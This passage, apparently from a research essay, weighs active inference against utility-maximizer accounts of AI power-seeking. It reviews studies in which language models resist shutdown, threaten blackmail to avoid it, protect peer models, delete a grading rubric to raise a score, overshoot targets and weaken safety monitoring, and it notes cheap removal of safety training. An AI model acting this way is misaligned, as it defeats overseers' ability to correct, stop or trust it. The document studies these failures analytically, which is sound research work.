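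In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the power-seeking argument. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He imagines a maximizer whose utilities we know nothing about, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. If one option lets the agent do everything another option allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

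This covers several classic instrumental goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the outcome that would have occurred without it, and it can also do other things. An agent that gets free information can ignore it, so learning doesn't reduce its options. Money, energy and computing power expand an agent's options in almost every direction, though Tarsney admits this involves a good deal of idealization.

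Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, with 8.3% for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first option, but an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it raises the chance of getting that outcome from 11% to 25%. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

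Tarsney thinks the argument is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power is useful for almost any goal. It is less informative about agents in a world like ours, where rivals are strong and seeking power is risky. He adds that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

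### Do these criticisms apply to active inference agents?

Thorstad's objections apply to arguments on both sides of the active inference debate. Someone who predicts that free energy minimizers will seize power has to say what preferences designers would give them and why those preferences would lead to a catastrophe. The reservoir example shows only that one agent with very simple preferences would take over one dam. Someone who expects active inference agents to be safe also has to describe their preferences.

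Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, so his results don't automatically apply to active inference agents. His more modest result does apply to an active inference agent that can observe outcomes and plan for what it might learn. If such an agent gains options and can still choose all the old ones, its best available score can't get worse, and for some preferences it will improve. The agent therefore has some tendency to keep its options open, even apart from the value it places on information.

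The stronger result fails for active inference agents. A maximizer always benefits from a larger set of options that extends in every direction, because it can move a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An active inference agent has nothing to gain once its forecast matches its preference distribution. If people already run the dam in a way that gives the agent its preferred chance of success, even absolute power would not improve its score.

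This is the best argument that a change of objective could make AI safer, but it only works if the agent can satisfy its preferences without taking power. Sharp preferences usually don't allow this, because people can rarely make a good outcome almost certain for a century. Preferences that an agent can satisfy today might also become impossible to satisfy if a drought, a war or a change of government made the forecast worse. The agent would then have a new reason to take control.

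## Which description fits the AI systems that exist?

The leading AI systems of 2026 fit neither description well. They are language models, which first learn to predict text, much as an active inference agent learns to predict its observations. Developers then train them with rewards, as they would train a reinforcement learner. The resulting models sometimes continue a task after people want them to stop, but they also drift from their goals, and a small change in their instructions can change which goals they appear to pursue. Engineers have also built active inference agents, but these are still too small to show how a capable one would behave.

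### How developers make a language model

A language model starts by guessing each next token in an enormous collection of text. The training software scores every guess and adjusts the model to lower the score:

Loss = −log P(next token | text so far)

Active inference writers call this loss "surprise." If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. If an adjustment raises that probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. At this stage of training, the model gets no reward, and its outputs don't affect the text it sees next.

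Developers then reward the model for what it writes. People, or another model trained to imitate their judgments, score its answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original text predictor, so the training maximizes:

E[reward] − (1/β) × D_KL[ new model ‖ original model ]

Kuhn used this trade-off to turn a utility maximizer into something close to an active inference agent. Suppose the original model answers an angry customer politely 20% of the time, and a polite answer gets a reward of 1 while a rude one gets 0. With a β of 2, the best new model is polite 65% of the time. A theorist could call it a maximizer that is penalized for changing its habits, or an agent whose preference distribution is 65% polite. With a β of 10, it is polite 99.98% of the time and resembles a maximizer under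 either description. We therefore can't use the formula for this stage to decide which theory is right.

More recently, developers have added training on long tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the whole model while it uses tools over many steps. In a programming task, for example, the reward might depend on whether the finished program passes its tests. This stage is the closest to the danger described in the classic argument, although we still can't tell from the training reward what goal the trained model has.

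### Language models as active inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argued that a language model is an unusual kind of active inference agent. Like other such agents, it has a generative model and adjusts it to reduce prediction error, in a process that approximates Bayesian inference. Active inference also holds that prediction alone is enough to learn a rich model of the world. Many critics of language models had expected the opposite, but Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that the models do learn something about the world behind the text. That finding doesn't specifically support active inference, since DragonGod expected the same just from thinking about what text contains.

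The theory also suggests why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Their training text is like scraps of conversation that jump every few minutes to different speakers, places and years. A listener who heard someone cry that heretics must die couldn't tell whether it came from a history lesson, a fantasy story or a person playing a video game, and would have to keep all three in mind. A system that learned from such scraps would easily produce statements that fit an imaginary world better than the real one. The model's output also becomes part of its input, which makes it hard for the model to separate its own claims from what someone told it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

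The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and co-authors had argued that language models differ fundamentally from living things, which learn by acting. Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is mostly one of degree. A model acts on the world when someone posts its text online or carries out its plans, when other software uses its output, and when it changes how a reader thinks. But it has no fast way to learn from the results. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and few of one generation's effects on the world influenced the next.

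Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this loop for commercial reasons. A model's published text could end up in its successor's training data, developers could train later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while people used it. The researchers predicted that models would then become more like agents and learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

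They also predicted that the models would become more self-aware. If you could see the world only through dozens of security cameras, you might find yourself on the screens by looking for your hair color, but it would be quicker to wave a hand and see who waved.

In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit summed up the argument as "the pure predictive state is unstable". The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the loop is already closed, because each token a model outputs becomes part of its input. Kulveit agreed that this happens while the model is running, but said that the model doesn't keep what it learns this way. He guessed that a model trained for so long without acting would have trouble learning cause and effect well later.

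The interview also covers where a language model's goals could come from. According to Kulveit, evolution has fixed some of an animal's predictions, such as its body temperature, so that experience can't revise them, and these predictions drive the animal to act. A model that has only learned to predict text has no such fixed predictions. Later training is meant to make some of its beliefs hard to revise, such as what a helpful assistant would say, and the model then acts by predicting the assistant's words.

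Filan doubted that such training could instill anything fundamental, because people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that the training is much shallower than the human version. A person's fixed predictions influence everything they learn from birth, while developers apply this training after a model has done most of its learning. If this is right, current models' goals are less firmly fixed than those of the agents in either theory.

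Kulveit told AXRP that the equations of active inference and reinforcement learning are compatible, and that his preference for active inference may be a matter of taste. In his view, its practical advantage is that it makes sense of the long first stage of training, in which there is no reward.

### Has the loop closed?

Developers have since closed much of the loop during training. An agent that edits and runs a program sees the result, such as an error message, within seconds, and reinforcement learning on such tasks changes the model permanently. Kulveit and colleagues had considered learning in an artificial training environment only a minimal version of closing the loop, because the model still learns nothing from what it does after release.

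As they predicted, the models became more like agents. But this is weak evidence for active inference, because developers trained the models to be agents, and a reinforcement learning theorist would have expected the same result. The distinctive prediction was that a drive to change the world would emerge from prediction error alone. Researchers could test this by training a model only to predict text, feeding it the consequences of its own output, and never giving it a reward. If the model began steering people toward saying things it could easily predict, that would be good evidence for the theory.

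Another of Kulveit's predictions is easier to check. A model trained on an internet full of conversations with ChatGPT should infer that it is probably ChatGPT. He said that many other companies' models did make this mistake. However, any good text predictor would make it, whether or not it was becoming an agent.

Agents that work for a long time also gradually depart from the task they were given, a problem that *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* calls goal drift. Neither theory leads us to expect this, since a utility maximizer should keep its goals, and so should an active inference agent with a fixed table of preferences. Goal drift fits better with Kulveit's picture of a text predictor whose goals developers added late. The paper's remedy is to leave the working model unchanged and train a separate agent to watch it and steer it back to the task.

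### Chasing a score

Some evidence for maximizer-like behavior comes from reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case in software engineering. One language model rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. Experts had already rated the same code, so the researchers could measure the model's error. A second model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions, and the system kept whichever version scored best.

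In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge had nothing to grade against and wrote paragraphs without ratings. Every part of the system had worked as specified. The researchers concluded that a fixed mechanical check should be able to overrule a model's approval, but never the reverse.

The system as a whole searched for a high score, so it is fair to call it a maximizer. But this doesn't show that the rewriting model wanted anything. A program that made random edits and kept the best-scoring ones, or an active inference program whose preferences covered only the measured error, could also end up deleting the rubric.

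Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked for the same tendency in language models that had satiable goals. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each test 10 times per model, with 100 steps per run. In one test, the model had to keep a randomly changing quantity within 10 units of a target, and both models largely succeeded. In another, the model had to do this for two independent quantities at once. Both models often did well for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target.

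In one of GPT-4o mini's runs, both targets were 100. After about 30 steps, the model began adding 15 units to one quantity, then 20, then 25. By the end it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

A reward maximizer would not have done this, although it looks like the behavior of a paperclip maximizer. Adding 325 units earned the model 325 points, while the penalty for overshooting was 10 points per unit, or about 110,000 points in that step alone. Both figures were available to the model.

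In another test, the model had 10 units to divide at each step between two goals, both worth pursuing without limit but with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from step 11 onward it gave everything to one goal. It earned about 254 points from the units, whereas finishing with equal totals would have earned about 337. The test also penalized imbalance, and in the last step the model gained about 0.9 points from its units and lost 460 to the penalty.

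Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may copy their own recent actions instead of consulting their instructions. They may have learned from training that more is usually better, or training may have added up separate rewards in a way that makes neglecting one acceptable. Long, repetitive sessions may also push a model into an unusual internal state. The researchers say their results describe behavior, not its underlying causes. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, go further and say the models' underlying mechanisms still seem biased toward a single unlimited objective.

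Copying explains the run from 15 to 20 to 25 at least as easily. A system trained to continue patterns will predict 30 next, and a language model acts by outputting its predictions. In a sense this is self-evidencing, because the model confirms its own prediction about what it will do. But it is nothing like the balanced behavior that active inference writers hope for, since the model's prediction of its own behavior had replaced the target it was supposed to meet. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the model's earlier actions, which it didn't need to perform the task well. If the runaway behavior stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

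Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs to illustrate these failures and did not report overall rates, so it is hard to say how common the failures are. Telling the models to balance their goals helped, but it didn't eliminate the problem. The models weren't always greedy. When harvesting a resource that regrew, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, but GPT-4o mini tended to take too little.

Larger models may also show more restraint. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) had groups of language models share a simulated fishery for 12 months. GPT-4o mini typically took more than 70% of the fish at the first harvest, and the stock collapsed within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half and kept the fishery going for the whole year. The task was different from those in *BioBlue* and had far fewer steps, so the study doesn't show that larger models would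 avoid runaway behavior over long periods. But it suggests that we shouldn't treat the behavior of two small models as typical of language models in general.

### Resistance to shutdown

According to the classic argument, capable agents will resist being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the evidence that some language models already do. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read in fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

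In the most extensive study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models usually found a way to keep answering problems. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, two of the three almost always complied, but the third still often resisted.

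Google DeepMind researchers then examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same kind of test. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown was more important. According to Thorstad, the same team found that three leading models also stopped resisting when they learned that a more capable system would replace them after they were wiped.

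The replacement result helps separate two reasons for avoiding shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot avoids it only for the sake of its task. An agent that prefers to keep existing, as the active inference white paper recommends, would have more reason to resist once it knew the shutdown was permanent. In this test, the models behaved as if they cared about the task and not about themselves. That behavior fits both a maximizer with a task to finish and an active inference agent with a sharp preference for solved math problems. It doesn't fit the idea that these models already have a lifelike drive to persist.

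Thorstad thinks such experiments are weak evidence about catastrophes, because none of the models could cause serious harm by continuing, the study covered a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He also points out that an agent's preferences can depend on what it has been asked to do. A dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but it may still drop it when its owner says so. Both formalisms can represent this by treating "finished the job" and "finished the job after someone said stop" as different outcomes.

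But clearer instructions work only if somebody thinks to give them, and an agent on a long task will meet obstacles nobody foresaw. In October 2026, OpenAI suggested that over-persistence might explain why some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The models' behavior in other experiments is harder to explain as an effort to finish a task. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on decisions about shutdown. When no other AI model was in the scenario, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself 1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2%. When the scenario included another AI model, these figures rose to 43% and 83%. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that a range of recent models also acted to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal.

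A maximizer that cared only about its assigned task would have no obvious reason to do this. University of California researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect those they care about (Fortune, 2026). This fits Kulveit's account, because a system that acts by predicting a character's words may also take on the character's loyalties. But the explanation doesn't require the rest of active inference, such as an attraction to uncertainty that the agent can later resolve.

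As with the robot that only twitches, a theorist could write a utility function to fit this behavior afterward, but the function would explain very little. The classic argument bases its predictions on goals that stay the same across situations, whereas these models' apparent goals depended heavily on who else was in the story.

None of these experiments offered a model a choice like the one between the heater and the furnace, so they didn't test the behavior that distinguishes the two theories.

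### Agents built with active inference

Some developers have built agents that follow active inference by design. *AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at VERSES and several universities, describes a program that learns simple arcade games from pixels. It divides each image into objects, sorts them into types, and learns a small set of motions, such as falling and bouncing, as well as what happens when objects meet. When a new observation fits its existing components poorly, it adds another, and every 500 frames it looks for components that it can merge.

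The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games they designed, which people can learn within minutes. AXIOM and two strong reinforcement learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, had 10,000 steps to learn each game. Averaged over ten runs, AXIOM scored higher than both rivals in six games and tied with the better one in two. In Hunt, it scored 206, compared with 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It scored lower than both in Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* describes the program's results as equal or better in every game. The other programs improved with more practice, so the test shows that AXIOM learns quickly, but not that it would still play better after longer training.

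AXIOM plans by simulating futures and scoring each one by its expected reward plus its expected information gain. When the researchers removed the information term, AXIOM's average reward rose in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The term helped in Bounce, but in games such as Gold it led the agent into informative states where it lost points. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how it models objects, and a reward maximizer could model them the same way. The designers also chose what earned points, so AXIOM is a poor example of an agent that doesn't depend on reward.

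AXIOM uses 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while DreamerV3 used 420 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than 100,000 times as many as the largest version of AXIOM. AXIOM's small size is partly an achievement, since it learns from little data and its updates take little compute. But its designers had to build in basic assumptions about objects, and they leave richer games such as Minecraft to future work. Language models already write software and help with scientific research.

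Engineers also hope to use active inference in robots. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, remarks that a team of toddlers would probably beat the current humanoid robot champions at football. He proposes building a robot from many small units that all minimize free energy and pass messages to one another. Each unit would update its beliefs when new data arrived, and the robot could act on its best current beliefs at any moment. If a sensor failed or the battery ran low, the robot's performance should decline gradually instead of collapsing.

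These properties could make a robot safer around people, but they concern its reliability, not its goals. De Vries objects that reinforcement learning requires people to design a reward function, and that an ordinary reinforcement learner can't question whether that function is right. His own active inference robots would instead have a preference model whose details they could learn from experience. An engineer would still have to specify what a cleaning robot, for example, should achieve, and the robot could learn the wrong details. De Vries reports no comparisons with other methods and writes that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". Most of the claimed advantages have appeared only in small experiments.

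We can't infer much about safety from the good behavior of such systems. AXIOM never resists shutdown, but its world contains only colored shapes, and no move in its games affects the computer it runs on. A reinforcement learner playing the same games would be just as harmless.

People can read AXIOM's model, which could matter for safety. The researchers could display where on the screen it predicted a loss of points, for example when a ball got past the player. Leventov and Wen hoped for agents whose beliefs and goals people could inspect. It's unclear whether the model would stay readable if it had to represent people, companies and computer code, which don't divide into a few colored objects with simple motions.

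Small agents could still help test the theory. Researchers could modify one of AXIOM's games to include a switch that sometimes ends play early and a move that disables the switch. They could then give some agents a sharp preference for a high score and others a preference that ordinary play satisfies. If the reasoning about the reservoir is right, the agents with the sharp preference would learn to disable the switch and the others would leave it alone.
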